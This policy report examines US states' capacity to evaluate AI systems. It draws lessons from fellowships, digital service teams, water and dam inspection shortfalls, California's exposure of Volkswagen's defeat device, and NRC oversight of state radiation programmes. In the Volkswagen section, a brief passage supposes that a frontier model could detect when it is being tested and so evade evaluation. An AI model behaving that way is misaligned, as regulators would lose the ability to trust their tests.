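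Govern For America wants donors to pay for AI fellows while states wait for their legislatures to fund permanent posts, though it accepts that donations can't meet long-term staffing needs. One state AI leader who wanted such a deputy said, "They don't need to be super technical." The deputy would work out the business case for AI tools and help staff adapt to them. Many donor-funded fellows would therefore probably spend their time helping agencies adopt AI.

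### How many fellows stay in government

Three published figures on retention seem to contradict one another, but they measure different things.

| Figure | Whom it covers | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | A recent Govern For America cohort | Fellows who stayed in government or "government-adjacent" roles |
| 17% | 438 technology and innovation fellows, 2011 to 2019 | Fellows still in government two jobs later |
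| 30 percentage points | Four fellowships, 17 cohorts | How much likelier fellows were than other finalists to hold a government job the year after |

The 85% comes from the organisation that runs the programme, and "government-adjacent" could include a consulting firm that sells to states.

The 17% comes from a study by Sarah Schacht, which FedManager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes* summarises. Schacht followed fellows from Code for America, Fuse Corps and the federal Presidential Innovation Fellows, mostly through LinkedIn and public CVs. She could not trace some of them within a year. The measure may also undercount people who took one government job and stayed in it. But these fellows resemble AI evaluators more closely than the others in the table do, because their programmes recruited for technology and innovation work.

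*Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) compared fellows with finalists who did not take part. The sample of 2,141 people included applicants to Govern For America and three programmes that do not specialise in technology. The 30-point gap in government employment shrank over time but lasted at least eight years. Of the finalists who did not take part, 57% also worked in government at some point, so many fellows would probably have done so anyway. The programmes may also have chosen the people most likely to stay. Even so, this is better evidence than a retention rate, because it compares people who all wanted the same opportunity.

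One of Schacht's theories about why fellows leave is that those who want to stay start looking for jobs too late, not knowing that they should begin six to eight months before the fellowship ends. If that is right, a state agency that opened a permanent post by then might keep someone it had already trained, at fairly low cost.

### The Colorado Digital Service

Colorado set up its digital service in 2019, inside the Governor's Office of Information Technology. WorkScoop's *Colorado’s new Digital Service spent its first year dealing with the pandemic* describes a plan to bring people into public service for a year or two. By December 2024, the standard term was three years, with two possible one-year extensions, according to a recruiting presentation by the team's director, Tuneberg (2024), in *Digital Government*.

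The team's hiring process differs a lot from the usual state examination. Members of the team read every application themselves and require at least five years' experience in the candidate's field. About one in five candidates gets past the screening interview. Those who do may complete a take-home assignment or present past work, and then talk through situations they would face in the job. The process takes six to eight weeks, while Linos and colleagues cite an average of 98 days, or 14 weeks, for the federal government. A state could hire evaluators the same way.

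The team has mostly built services. It launched the state's universal preschool programme, which served more than 40,000 children in its first year, and helped deliver Covid exposure alerts to phones. It also wrote 20 small contracts that made vendors more accountable for what they delivered. Its 2024 organisation chart showed five designers, four product managers, four other managers, two engineers and a procurement specialist. That mix suits building a benefits website, but a team checking a fraud model would need more engineers and someone trained in statistics.

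In late 2025 the Colorado Office of Information Technology (2025) asked legislators for $462,930 for three technologists with expertise in generative AI and digital services (2.8 full-time posts in the first year). If the whole sum is for staff, that is about $165,000 per post. This is more than the $141,000 Colorado budgets for an assistant attorney general, including central costs, but less than half of what the Institute for Progress assumed for a national evaluator with overhead.

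The three specialists would have worked on the services residents use most. The legislature's budget committee turned down a broad AI staffing request from the office in March 2026, according to Citizen Portal's *JBC punts AI compliance decision, approves partial IT accessibility funding* (2026), an AI-written summary of the meeting. This was probably the same request. The office has since planned a reorganisation to spread the digital service's methods more widely, which could help the state buy better software but would not replace the specialists.

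### New Jersey's innovation office

New Jersey has done more than most states to make its team permanent. In January 2026, Governor Phil Murphy signed a law turning the Office of Innovation into the New Jersey Innovation Authority, according to the authority's *Innovation Updates* (2026). The authority is "in, but not of" the Treasury, a legal form that usually gives a body some independence from the department that houses it. The incoming governor, Mikie Sherrill, kept Dave Cole as its head, according to *Governor-elect Mikie Sherrill Announces that Dave Cole Will Continue* (2026). A later governor could not abolish the authority without a change in the law, but the legislature could still cut its budget.

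The New Jersey Office of Innovation's *2025 Impact Report* (2025) lists a free tax-filing tool, improvements to 13 call centres and an AI assistant that 15,000 public employees have used. The assistant costs $1 per user per month. In both 2024 and 2025, the office's data scientists used AI to search several state databases for children eligible for $120 in summer grocery benefits, and found about 100,000 additional children each year.

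The grocery project is close to an evaluator's work. Someone who can match a child's records across databases could probably also match an employer's applicant log to its hiring decisions. But the office judges its work mainly by time and money saved, the number of users served, and user satisfaction. An evaluator would also want to know how many eligible children the search missed, and whether it missed some groups more often than others.

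### Where the federal technologists went

At the start of 2025, the federal government had two well-known digital teams. 18F, inside the General Services Administration, built open-source tools and advised agencies on technology. The US Digital Service (USDS), founded in 2014, sent technologists to help agencies with important projects.

The General Services Administration fired all of 18F's employees when it closed the unit on February 28, 2025. *GSA shutting down 18F was 'retaliation' by DOGE* (Heckman, 2025) reports that eighty of them later appealed, arguing that the administration had targeted them unlawfully. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting effort, took over USDS, which was recruiting again by January 2026. *US DOGE Service is hiring following mass workforce losses across the government* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) found few details of what USDS was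 doing.

There is no published count of how many people from these teams went to work for states. Civic Match, a job-matching service for former federal workers, placed 187 people in state and local government in about a year. Smart Cities Dive reports that about 40% went into human resources or operations, 14% into public health and human services, and 7% into education and workforce jobs. The remaining 73 or so went into all other fields combined, including technology. Others will have found jobs without the service, so the total is unclear, as *Former federal workers follow their 'calling' to state and city jobs* (2026) notes.

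Pennsylvania has hired far more former federal employees, about 800 by March 2026. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists their fields as law enforcement, public safety, human services and health care, among others. An earlier Inquirer article (2025) listed the job titles with several hires each, and none was technical. They included trainee corrections officer, liquor store clerk and benefits caseworker.

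A few former federal technologists have taken top state and city jobs. In August 2026, California chose Ayushi Roy, formerly of 18F, as its chief technology officer, according to *California names former 18F official as chief technology officer* (Fox-Sowell, 2026). Roy replaces Jonathan Porat, who had told reporters that the state knew only what agencies reported about their AI systems. New York City's chief technology officer, Lisa Gelobter, once worked at USDS. Andrea Fletcher, who runs Virginia's new digital service, previously led digital strategy at the agency that manages Medicare and Medicaid, according to *Alexandria resident named to lead Virginia's new digital service team* (Belmore, 2026).

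Three appointments don't show that the federal cuts gave states many new evaluators, though a good leader can recruit others and tell when a vendor's answer makes no sense. States also face renewed competition from the federal Tech Force, a programme aimed mainly at early-career technologists. It hoped to recruit about 1,000 people for its first cohort, according to FedScoop, and had received 6,000 applications by February 2026 (Defense One, 2026).

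### The few cases of testing AI

Fellows and digital teams measure some of the AI tools they introduce. The last column of the table below is a judgement about what a fuller evaluation would cover.

| Who | AI tool | What they measured | What a fuller evaluation would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, with a former fellow leading the pilot | ChatGPT for 175 employees | Users' estimates of time saved, and their satisfaction | Errors in the drafts and summaries |
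| New Jersey's innovation office | Software that copies information from documents into forms | 95% accuracy | Which fields it gets wrong, and for whom |
| New Jersey's innovation office | Search for children eligible for grocery benefits | Children found | Eligible children missed, and ineligible children included |

Of these, New Jersey's accuracy figure comes closest to a real test. If it refers to individual fields, a form with 20 fields would contain one error on average. An error may be acceptable in a phone number that someone checks later, but not in the income figure used to decide a family's benefits.

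Other state staff have found serious faults during pilots. Govern For America describes a state that tried using AI to write parts of police reports. The model had trouble distinguishing a gun that an officer found in a car from one that someone drew during the incident. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* reports that Maryland's labor department is working with academic researchers to test whether AI can train staff and help caseworkers with paperwork.

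These are worthwhile checks, but in each case an agency was deciding how it would use AI. None of the programmes' published records describes a fellow or digital service team auditing a private company's AI system, or testing another agency's system against that agency's wishes. Some useful work may have gone unrecorded, because a team that talks an agency out of a bad purchase may not publish anything about it. Still, states can't treat these programmes as a proven source of independent evaluators.

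Digital teams may find it easiest to start by evaluating software that the government is considering buying. ARLnow's *Governor Spanberger Appoints Virginia Digital Service Director* (2026) reports that one purpose of the Virginia team is to save money by preventing bad state contracts. Such contracts can be expensive. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Michigan abandoned a $47 million system for detecting unemployment fraud with a 93% false positive rate, then paid $20 million to settle a lawsuit and $78 million for a replacement. A small team could have tested the software on a few hundred old claims with known outcomes before the agency relied on it. This would not catch every fault, as Amsterdam's live pilot showed, but it would very likely catch one that large.

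### What is lost when a term ends

An evaluator who needs six months to learn the job spends half of a one-year fellowship learning it, compared with a quarter of a two-year term or a tenth of a five-year term. Some cases also last longer than a fellowship. The journalists who tested Rotterdam's welfare model needed nearly two years to obtain it, so a fellow who began a similar case might leave before running any tests.

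Burton (2026), in *Mamdani's PIT Crews*, makes a related criticism of New York City's new Public Interest Technology Crews, five small teams that will build digital tools with city agencies. Burton, who has led technology projects in the federal government, expects the teams to produce one-off products in the style of USDS without fixing the city's underlying problems. Purchasing is slow, for example, and the city holds civil service exams for technology jobs only once a year.

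Supporters of fixed terms can reply that much of a fellow's work can remain in use after the fellow leaves. A fellow could write software that recalculates impact ratios from an applicant log, or a set of matched applications for testing hiring tools, and permanent staff could keep using both. This works best for tasks that change little. Tests of frontier models have to be kept up to date, and a state that relied on fellows for this would have to rebuild its expertise every couple of years.

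California has tried a different approach with its Governor's Innovation Fellows, who appear to be mostly existing state employees. Participants quoted by the California Office of Data and Innovation include a human resources manager and a procurement supervisor. They already know how the state works and have jobs to return to, so the state should lose less knowledge when their fellowships end. The second cohort had 21 fellows. A short programme might teach a procurement supervisor to demand error rates and testing access in a contract, though it won't train one as a machine-learning engineer.

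### Donors and future employers

Donor money helps a state that can't wait for its next budget, but the grant may end before the legislature agrees to take over the salaries. New York City has limited this risk. The Rockefeller Foundation is supporting one of the city's five crews through a fund linked to the mayor's office (The Rockefeller Foundation, *Mayor Mamdani Launches “Public Interest Technology (PIT) Crew”*, 2026), so the other four would presumably survive if the foundation withdrew.

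A donor may also have an interest in the results. Microsoft helped fund Govern For America's study of state AI staffing, which names Microsoft's Copilot among the ready-made tools states could use. The organisation kept full editorial control, and there is no sign that the grant changed its findings. But a company accused of selling a biased product would ask who paid the evaluator, especially if the money came from a competitor. Donors without a stake in AI companies could avoid most of this problem by paying into a common fund and having no say over which systems the fellows test.

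The fellows' career plans are harder to deal with. In Schacht's study, about 20% became vendors to government within two years. A fellow who hopes to work for an AI company may hesitate to accuse it of hiding a fault, and may learn things its competitors would like to know. Permanent staff can also leave for industry, but someone on a two-year term knows from the start they will soon need another job. Schacht recommends a waiting period before former fellows can sell to government. A state could also ban fellows from evaluating a likely future employer, though both rules would put off some of the most skilled applicants.

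### Teams that need an invitation

Digital service teams usually depend on agencies' cooperation. The Colorado team's working principles include "We are not here to judge," which is good advice for designers helping an overworked benefits office, but evaluators have to judge. If the same team did both jobs, agencies might stop inviting it in or show it only their best systems.

Legal authority can come from the office that hosts the technologist. A fellow working for an attorney general could help draft a subpoena for an applicant log and then analyse the log. A digital service team could have similar influence over state agencies if it had the power to stop a contract. Burton thinks New York City missed a chance to give its technology office that power when a mayoral commission proposed changes to the city charter in July 2026. The commission's final proposals did not include that power.

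The city's first crew will at least work with an enforcement agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which missed most of the problems in published hiring audits. The crew is building the department an online form for complaints about subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The city could extend the form to cover hiring software, though few rejected applicants would know they had anything to report. The crews will also include data experts, who could do more for enforcement by checking some employers' original records.

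## Technical duties given to states without enough money

States were checking drinking water and dams long before anyone asked them to check AI systems. Both jobs need trained staff, but lawmakers have repeatedly made them unfunded mandates, which are duties assigned without enough money to hire the people needed to carry them out. Water and dam programmes, unlike AI offices, are old enough to show how an unfunded mandate affects an agency over ten or twenty years.

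### How a duty arrives without money

Congress can require states to do something without funding it, and a state legislature can do the same to its own agency, as California's did with the inventory of AI systems. Legislators get credit for the duty when they vote for it, and the cost falls later on someone else's budget.

Congress tried to limit its own use of unfunded mandates with the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act* (2023), the Congressional Budget Office must estimate whether a bill approved by a committee would cost state, local and tribal governments more than a set amount in any of its first five years. The amount rises with inflation and was $99 million in 2023. If a bill exceeds that amount, any member can raise a point of order, an objection that can stop the chamber from considering the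 bill.

The act does not require Congress to pay for anything, and it excludes many requirements. Conditions on federal grants mostly do not count as mandates, and neither do duties that come with a voluntary federal programme. Provisions on discrimination are also exempt.

The threshold also applies to the combined cost for all the governments affected. If Congress ordered all 50 states to set up the ten-person AI evaluation team costed earlier, at ordinary state pay, the total would be about $87 million a year, below the 2023 threshold. If the order concerned discrimination by hiring software, the act would probably not apply, whatever the cost. The act also covers only federal laws and rules, so it doesn't help an agency whose own legislature assigns it work without funding.

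### How states took over drinking water

The Safe Drinking Water Act lets the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) hand enforcement to a state, an arrangement called primacy. The state must adopt standards at least as strict as the federal ones, have procedures for enforcing them, report violations to the EPA and run a programme to certify the laboratories that analyse the water. Local water systems test for contaminants, and the state makes sure they do. At least every three years, state staff must also visit each system that draws on rivers or lakes and carry out a "sanitary survey" of its equipment, records and management.

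If a state does not act on a violation, the EPA can give it 30 days' notice and must then enforce the rules itself. It can also revoke the state's primacy. Because states apply for primacy, their participation is formally voluntary, and much of the cost probably falls outside the 1995 act.

States' drinking water work has grown faster than the federal funding for it. That funding did not rise for a decade while prices rose by 20%, according to a report by the Association of State Drinking Water Administrators (ASDWA), summarised by the law firm Mitchell Williams (2018). The funding therefore lost about a sixth of its value. Using replies from 25 states, the association estimated that extra demands outside the regulations took up the equivalent of 148 full-time staff nationally in 2018.

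ASDWA (2020) estimated that the states were $375 million short of what they needed in 2020 and expected the gap to reach $469 million by 2029. It attributed the gap to the pandemic and to new work on unregulated chemicals and toxic algae. The main federal grant has recently been about $116 million a year, and it would have had to more than quadruple to close the 2020 gap on its own. The association represents the programmes that would receive the money, so its estimate of what they need may be too high.

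Even new federal spending on water can leave a state with fewer staff. States pay for some of their technical assistance out of a share of the federal loan money for pipes and treatment plants. ASDWA (2023) told the Senate that this share shrank as members of Congress directed more of the money to particular projects.

There is less evidence on how this affected inspections. ASDWA's *Public Health Implications of Flat Funding* quotes a warning that Pennsylvania would inspect its 8,500 water systems less often, but that is a forecast from people asking for money rather than a count of missed inspections.

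The effect on reporting is much better documented. GAO's *Drinking Water* (2011), a study by Congress's audit office, used the EPA's checks of 14 states' files in 2009. Those states had failed to report, or had misreported, 26% of violations of health standards and 84% of monitoring violations, where a water system had not done its tests or had not reported the results on time. Officials blamed poor training and guidance as well as too few staff and too little money.

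The EPA then stopped checking the files in 2010 because it lacked the money. GAO recommended that it start again, but in 2022 the EPA said it had no plans to, and the recommendation was still open as of April 2026. The agency is instead building a new data system, which may make reporting easier but will not by itself reveal violations that states never entered.

### What the inspectors in Jackson already knew

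In July 2015, laboratory results showed too much lead in samples from the water system in Jackson, Mississippi, which serves about 160,000 people. The state health department did not tell the city until January 2016, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *State Program Deficiencies and Inadequate EPA Oversight of State Enforcement* (2024).

State staff visited Jackson regularly between 2015 and 2021. They recorded missing or broken equipment and a system that could not supply water in a power cut, and they often found the same faults in later years. But they did not consistently classify serious faults as "significant deficiencies", a category that requires a city to reply with a plan within 45 days. The department had no working procedures for enforcement and took no formal action to make the city comply. The EPA does not see survey reports unless it asks for them.

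Federal inspectors finally visited in February 2020 and found crews repairing five or six broken water lines a day. They also found that the city still relied on wells it had told the state it would stop using as a main source. From 2017 to 2021, the system averaged 55 breaks a year for every 100 miles of pipe, against an industry benchmark of no more than 15. In August 2022, a flood disabled the main treatment plant and left around 150,000 people without water. Congress later provided $600 million.

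A shortage of inspectors explains little of this. State staff had visited and recorded many of the faults, and forwarding a laboratory result or writing an enforcement procedure costs very little. The city did lack money for repairs, and an earlier audit, the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Lack of State Financial Support and Local Capacity Prolonged Jackson, Mississippi Drinking Water Issues* (2024), held the state partly responsible for that shortage.

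### Dams per inspector

States regulate about 86,500 of the roughly 91,900 dams in the national inventory, and private owners hold most of the country's dams. The average state has about ten inspectors, or one for every 173 dams, according to the *Roadmap to Reducing Dam Safety Risks* from the Association of State Dam Safety Officials (ASDSO). State dam safety budgets in 2023 ranged from nothing in Alabama to $24 million in California, and staff sizes range from two people to more than 80, according to ASDSO.

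| State and year | Regulated dams | Staff | Dams per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, 2012 | 2,380 | Fewer than 2 | More than 1,190 |
| Michigan, 2020 | 1,059 | 2 inspectors | About 530 |
| Texas, 2021 | 4,049 | 21 field inspectors | About 190 |
| Average state, 2023 | 1,734 | About 10 inspectors | About 173 |
| Michigan, 2026 | More than 1,000 | 8 | About 130 |

South Carolina's whole dam safety budget in 2011 was $65,000, or $27 per dam. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Dam Inspectors Fear the Deluge* (2012) reported that Alabama had no dam safety programme, which left many of its 2,000 or more dams without any oversight. Nobody can say how much harm this did, because national counts of dam failures come from state reports, and a state that inspects no dams has little to report.

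A dam inspector's work can grow without any change in the law. Regulators class a dam as "high-hazard" if its failure would probably kill someone, so building houses below a dam can move it into that class. The number of state-regulated high-hazard dams rose from 9,525 in 2005 to 13,421 in 2023, according to ASDSO's *Dam Safety in the States* (2024).

Texas's dam safety programme had 26 staff in every year from 2014 to 2020, according to *Resource Needs for the Dam Safety Program* (2021), by the state's environmental agency, TCEQ. Over the same period, the number of dams the programme had to inspect every five years rose from 1,568 to 1,806. By 2020 it was completing 89% of the inspections due, and the state's auditors found that it did not follow up properly on maintenance.

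It was also losing engineers. The programme hires graduates and trains them for several years until they qualify for a professional licence, but then often loses them to private firms. Recruitment bonuses and targeted pay rises from 2018 did not stop this. Low turnover among Texas's information technology staff is therefore weak evidence that states can keep people they have just trained in a skill that private employers want.

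The agency asked for 11 more people. The legislature had already limited the workload in a cheaper way, by exempting many smaller dams on private land from the safety rules, temporarily in 2011 and permanently in 2013. By 2021 the exemption covered 3,265 dams, 92 of them in poor condition. Owners still have to maintain exempt dams, but the state does not routinely check.

### Two inspectors and the Edenville Dam

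Michigan had three dam inspectors until 2005, when lawmakers abolished the unit to save money. They restored it seven months later with two inspectors. Two people could hardly inspect each regulated dam every three to five years, as required, so the state had private owners hire their own inspectors. Bridge Michigan's *Edenville Dam inspector* describes the state inspectors' remaining work as a mix of paperwork, phone calls, meetings and some field visits. When a dam owner had no money for repairs, the state's inspector sometimes reported the same fault in repeated inspections.

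In September 2018 the unit became responsible for the Edenville Dam, after the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission revoked the owner's licence to generate power there. The commission had tried for years to make the owner enlarge the spillway, the channel that lets floodwater past a dam. The state's inspectors made a cursory visit and rated the dam "fair". On May 19, 2020, the dam collapsed, and the flood destroyed another dam downstream. Ten thousand people fled, and the damage exceeded $200 million.

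Michigan then asked for an outside review. ASDSO (2020) found the programme "extremely understaffed" and recommended 11 people, including two enforcement officers. The reviewers also found that for decades the state had seldom enforced its rules strictly, and that it never required owners of high-hazard dams to have an engineer re-examine the whole structure. Staff turnover was not a serious problem, although private firms paid much more.

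But more inspectors might not have saved the dam. *Investigation of Failures of Edenville and Sanford Dams* (France, Alvi and colleagues, 2022) traced the collapse to loose sand that the builders left uncompacted in the 1920s. The sand suddenly lost its strength under high water. Someone walking along the embankment could not have seen that the sand was loose. Test borings had shown loose sand, yet engineers had analysed the stability of only two cross-sections of the 6,000-foot embankment, neither in the part that failed. The federal commission had regulated the dam for about three decades, under stricter flood standards than Michigan's, but also missed the fault.

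The investigators think that an analysis of the right section of the dam would have exposed the weakness, and that the owner could have afforded to fix it. No rule required that analysis. A team of 11 working under the same rules would have visited more often and read more reports, but it might still have rated the dam "fair".

### Was money the cause?

A lack of money clearly limited how often and how closely these agencies could inspect. It also left known faults uncorrected at the Edenville Dam, whose owner could not pay the $5 million to $10 million for a bigger spillway. France and colleagues conclude that public ownership or a public-private partnership set up many years earlier would have made the upgrade affordable and almost certainly prevented the 2020 failure.

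The inspection unit's own shortage is harder to excuse, because it reflects a lack of political will more than a lack of money. Michigan spent about $374 per regulated dam in 2018, while the average state spent $695. Reaching the average would have cost roughly $340,000 a year. Expert groups and the state's environment department had warned of underfunding in 2004, 2007, 2016 and 2018. Mark Coscarelli, who led the 2007 effort, told Bridge Michigan that legislators weigh health care and criminal justice against "some boring old dams".

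Pay mattered most in Texas. Michigan's legal authority was weaker than it looked, because fining an owner who cannot afford repairs leaves even less money for them. Some states partly address this by charging fees. Pennsylvania puts fees from private dam owners into a fund that helps with the costs. In Jackson, the state had the power to act but did not use it.

National figures also suggest that bigger state budgets do not ensure that dams get repaired. State dam safety budgets rose by about 60% in ten years, yet the share of high-hazard dams needing repair grew from 6% in 2005 to 19% in 2024. Some of that increase may reflect better inspection, but inspectors cannot make a bankrupt owner fix the faults they find.

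After the 2020 Edenville disaster, Michigan expanded the unit to eight people and spent $44.5 million in grants on 56 projects to repair, remove or study dams. The grants ended in May 2025 with nothing to replace them, although experts think the state's dams need more than $1 billion of work. In April 2026, floodwater came within five inches of the top of the Cheboygan Dam. Bills now before the legislature would require more frequent inspections and create new repair funds, but *Planning to hold back dam disasters* (2026), from the state's environment department (EGLE), notes that they put no money in the funds. Michigan may therefore be about to create another unfunded mandate.

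### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI oversight can grow the way dam safety work does. New houses downstream turn a minor dam into a dangerous one, and new AI features in ordinary software gave Colorado's technology office more products to assess. Both fields also rely on private inspectors. Michigan's dam owners hire the people who inspect their dams, New York City's employers hire the people who audit their hiring tools, and officials mostly see the resulting report.

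Water tests stay useful for much longer than tests of frontier AI models. The EPA's manual for certifying water laboratories dates from 2005, with supplements from 2008 and 2012, and the inspector general still cited it in 2024. A chemist who learns these methods can use them for years. A test of frontier models can become obsolete almost at once, as the British institute's hardest cyber range did. On a flat budget, a water programme does fewer tests each year but they remain useful, while a frontier AI office would soon be left with tests that revealed little, even if it kept all its staff.

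Checking hiring software is closer to testing water because the impact ratio is a fixed calculation, and an analyst who can do it this year can still do it in five years. An office with a small, steady budget could keep doing this work if it had the power to get the applicant records.

States that check water also have national standards to apply and a federal agency that can take over if they fail. This did not protect Jackson, but it eventually brought in inspectors who recognised how serious the problems were. No federal body has that role for the AI duties that states have given themselves.

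A neglected AI office may also never face the kind of disaster that led Michigan to increase its dam staff from two to eight. People can see a dam collapse and flood a town, and a resident filmed the collapse at Edenville. But a job applicant rejected by a biased tool usually doesn't know that software was involved, so years of bad oversight could pass without an event that makes a legislature reconsider the budget.

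## Technical regulators that states did build

States have built technical regulators that work. In 2015 California's air regulator helped expose Volkswagen's emissions cheating. Forty-one states now license and inspect the users of radioactive materials, and state insurance regulators share specialists who can examine pricing models. In 2007 California paid university scientists to try to break into the voting machines its counties used, and the scientists succeeded.

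### A regulator with its own laboratory

California set up its Air Resources Board in 1967, three years before the EPA existed. Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the state, it has to bring its data to the board, which must certify that the model meets California's emissions limits. By contrast, the inspectors enforcing New York City's hiring law had to find the employers themselves, and many employers had privately decided that the law did not cover them.

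The board employs well over a thousand people, many of them engineers and scientists. In 2015 its laboratory was in El Monte, near Los Angeles, where staff ran cars on rollers while instruments analysed the exhaust. Drivers' registration fees pay for much of the board's vehicle work, and manufacturers pay fees for certification. The legislature still has to approve the spending, but the work competes less with schools and prisons for money than it would if general taxes paid for it.

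The board is the strongest state regulator in this field, but it depends partly on federal permission. The Clean Air Act lets California, alone among the states, set its own emission limits for new vehicles, because it was regulating them before the federal government did. California needs a federal waiver for each set of rules, and other states may then copy them. In June 2025 Congress and President Trump cancelled the waivers behind three of its newer vehicle rules, and California sued.

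### How the board caught Volkswagen

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the official laboratory test for years. EPA explains that they carried a "defeat device", software that detected when a car was being tested and turned the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving the controls did much less, and the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, at up to 40 times the legal limit.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the first evidence. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research non-profit, had paid them less than $100,000 to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on the road with portable equipment. The council expected American diesels to be clean and wanted to hold them up as an example to Europe. On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both passed the standard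 test on the rollers at El Monte. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit even on the road, so faulty equipment was unlikely to explain the Volkswagens' results.

The researchers raised their concerns in mid-2014, according to Cars.com's timeline, *VW Diesel Crisis*. The board and the EPA asked Volkswagen to explain, and the company blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. At meeting after meeting, Volkswagen offered a new theory and staff went back to the laboratory to test it, according to the board's spokesman, Stanley Young, in Kim and Kerley (2015), *How Volkswagen Fooled Regulators Around the World*. "Every time we kept on finding the same result," Young said.

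In December 2014 Volkswagen promised to fix the cars. In May 2015 the board's engineers began testing repaired cars in the laboratory and on the road, and found that emissions were still too high. They then wrote their own test, which ran one phase of the standard laboratory drive repeatedly. Emissions climbed as the car kept running, even though its exhaust treatment was hot enough to work.

By the summer, none of Volkswagen's explanations fitted the data. The board and the EPA made clear that they would not certify the company's 2016 diesels until it explained the results. Volkswagen admitted to the defeat device in early September, and both agencies issued formal notices on September 18, according to the California Air Resources Board's *Volkswagen Information & Document Archive*. Capitol Weekly's *California story* credits the board's aggressive questioning for the admission and reports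 a resulting $14.7 billion settlement and $4.7 billion in fines.

The board kept checking after the admission, and in January 2016 it rejected Volkswagen's first recall plan for the 2-litre cars (Flaccus and Biesecker, 2016, *California regulators reject Volkswagen recall plan*). The case eventually involved more than half a million vehicles nationally, over 80,000 of them registered in California, according to the California Air Resources Board's *CARB and U.S. EPA announce approval of final Volkswagen diesel modification*.

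State employees tested the cars directly and designed a new test when the standard one proved useless. But the board had been certifying these cars since the 2009 model year without noticing anything wrong. Its test was fixed and public, so Volkswagen's engineers knew exactly what the software had to recognise. A vendor could tune a hiring tool to a known set of paired applications in much the same way, and a frontier model that could tell when it was being tested would pose a similar problem.

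LA Weekly also asked why the board had taken 18 months to act. The delay was partly because officials spent several of those months waiting for a repair that did not work. Laboratory staff could show early on that something was wrong, but they needed the threat to Volkswagen's sales to find out what it was.

### How states take over radioactive materials

Hospitals use radioactive sources to treat cancer, and industrial firms use them to check welds and measure soil. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, licenses these uses unless a state has signed an agreement to take over. The NRC still regulates nuclear power plants in every state.

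Kentucky signed the first agreement to oversee radioactive materials in 1962. Connecticut became the 40th "Agreement State" in September 2025, taking on 104 licences (NRC, 2025). Indiana took on 213 a year later (gHale, 2026, *Indiana Gains Oversight of Radioactive Materials*). Each of these states now issues the licences, inspects the users and punishes violations.

NRC's *State of Indiana* (2026) describes how the handover works. The governor certifies that the state has an adequate programme and asks for an agreement. NRC staff then assess the programme against 28 criteria, which cover the state's laws, inspection schedule and staff qualifications. The NRC publishes its assessment, invites public comment on matters including whether the state has enough staff, and decides whether to sign.

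Indiana had to analyse its expected workload and show that the equivalent of four full-time technical staff could handle it. The staff needed a science or engineering degree, or equivalent education and experience, and supervisors needed at least five years' experience in radiation protection. The staff had already joined federal inspections in Indiana and trained with federal licensing staff. The agreement took effect eight months after the governor's request, but the state had prepared its law, rules and staff beforehand.

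It matters whether an agency has the staff before it receives a duty. Indiana showed that it had the staff and then received the duty. California's technology department was given the duty to list high-risk AI systems, but the governor's next budget proposal did not include staff for the work.

### How federal reviewers check a state's staff

The NRC keeps checking state programs after the handover. Its review teams include inspectors from other states, who know the work and can bring good ideas back to their own programs. Giantelli, who heads the NRC branch responsible for the agreements, reported that 21 of the 57 team members in fiscal year 2025 were state employees.

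The NRC's *Arkansas Final IMPEP Report* (2026) shows what a review involves. Arkansas filled in a questionnaire, and a team from the NRC, Colorado, New Jersey and Tennessee then spent four days with the programme. The team read 24 inspection reports, and one member had already accompanied five state inspectors to hospitals and industrial sites. The team also looked at how quickly the state filled vacancies and whether each inspector had qualified for each type of work. In Arkansas, new inspectors qualify only after they take courses, practise under supervision and carry out an inspection while a senior colleague watches.

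The team found that Arkansas inspectors did not routinely watch any of the state's ten licensed industrial radiography firms at work in the field, a fault that better staffing figures would not have revealed. These firms use radioactive sources to photograph the inside of metal parts. Five of them kept their sources in other states, and inspectors had checked on them every year by phone or video.

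If a programme is weak, the NRC can place it under heightened oversight, which requires an improvement plan and regular calls. The next step is probation, in which the NRC writes to the governor and issues a press release. The agreements also provide for suspension or termination.

In fiscal year 2024, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rated 36 of 40 radioactive materials programmes (39 run by states and one by the NRC) adequate, and the other four "adequate" but needing improvement (*Annual Report on the National Materials Program Performance for Fiscal Year 2024*, 2025). The second rating can cover a wide range of performance. The NRC rated no programme inadequate from 2019 to 2024, although it put Mississippi on probation in 2022.

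| State | What went wrong | What the state did | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas | Reviewers rated staffing unsatisfactory in 2024 | Raised staff pay by about 60% | Staffing satisfactory in the 2025 review |
| Mississippi | Director, team leader and two inspectors left in November 2021 | Added posts and contractors, and raised fees by 25% | Adequate in the 2025 review |
| Washington | Inspections fell behind as experienced staff left | Raised fees by 31% and pay by 20%, and hired contractors | Still under heightened oversight in August 2025 |
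| New York | Rules years out of date, and weak reviews of device designs | Gave the device reviews back to the NRC | Still under heightened oversight after the 2024 review |

Arkansas is the most encouraging of these examples for a state that wants AI evaluators. Its programme has only seven people, and it filled every post. The state moved its technical posts into a different job classification so that it could pay more, and raised pay twice within 18 months. It also offered flexible working and more training, so higher pay may not be the only reason it succeeded.

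Washington's experience shows how long the damage from staff losses can last. The state's director of radiation protection, Jill Wood, listed the causes at a 2025 conference, in slides published with the Organization of Agreement States' *Being on "NRC Probation"*. Pay was 35% below the industry average, and the state had not adjusted it since 2007. The section had eight new supervisors between 2018 and 2024. Experienced inspectors retired, leaving nobody to train their replacements, some of whom did not know how often the NRC required each site to be inspected. A radioactive leak at Seattle's Harborview medical centre, and then the pandemic, took up much of the remaining staff's time.

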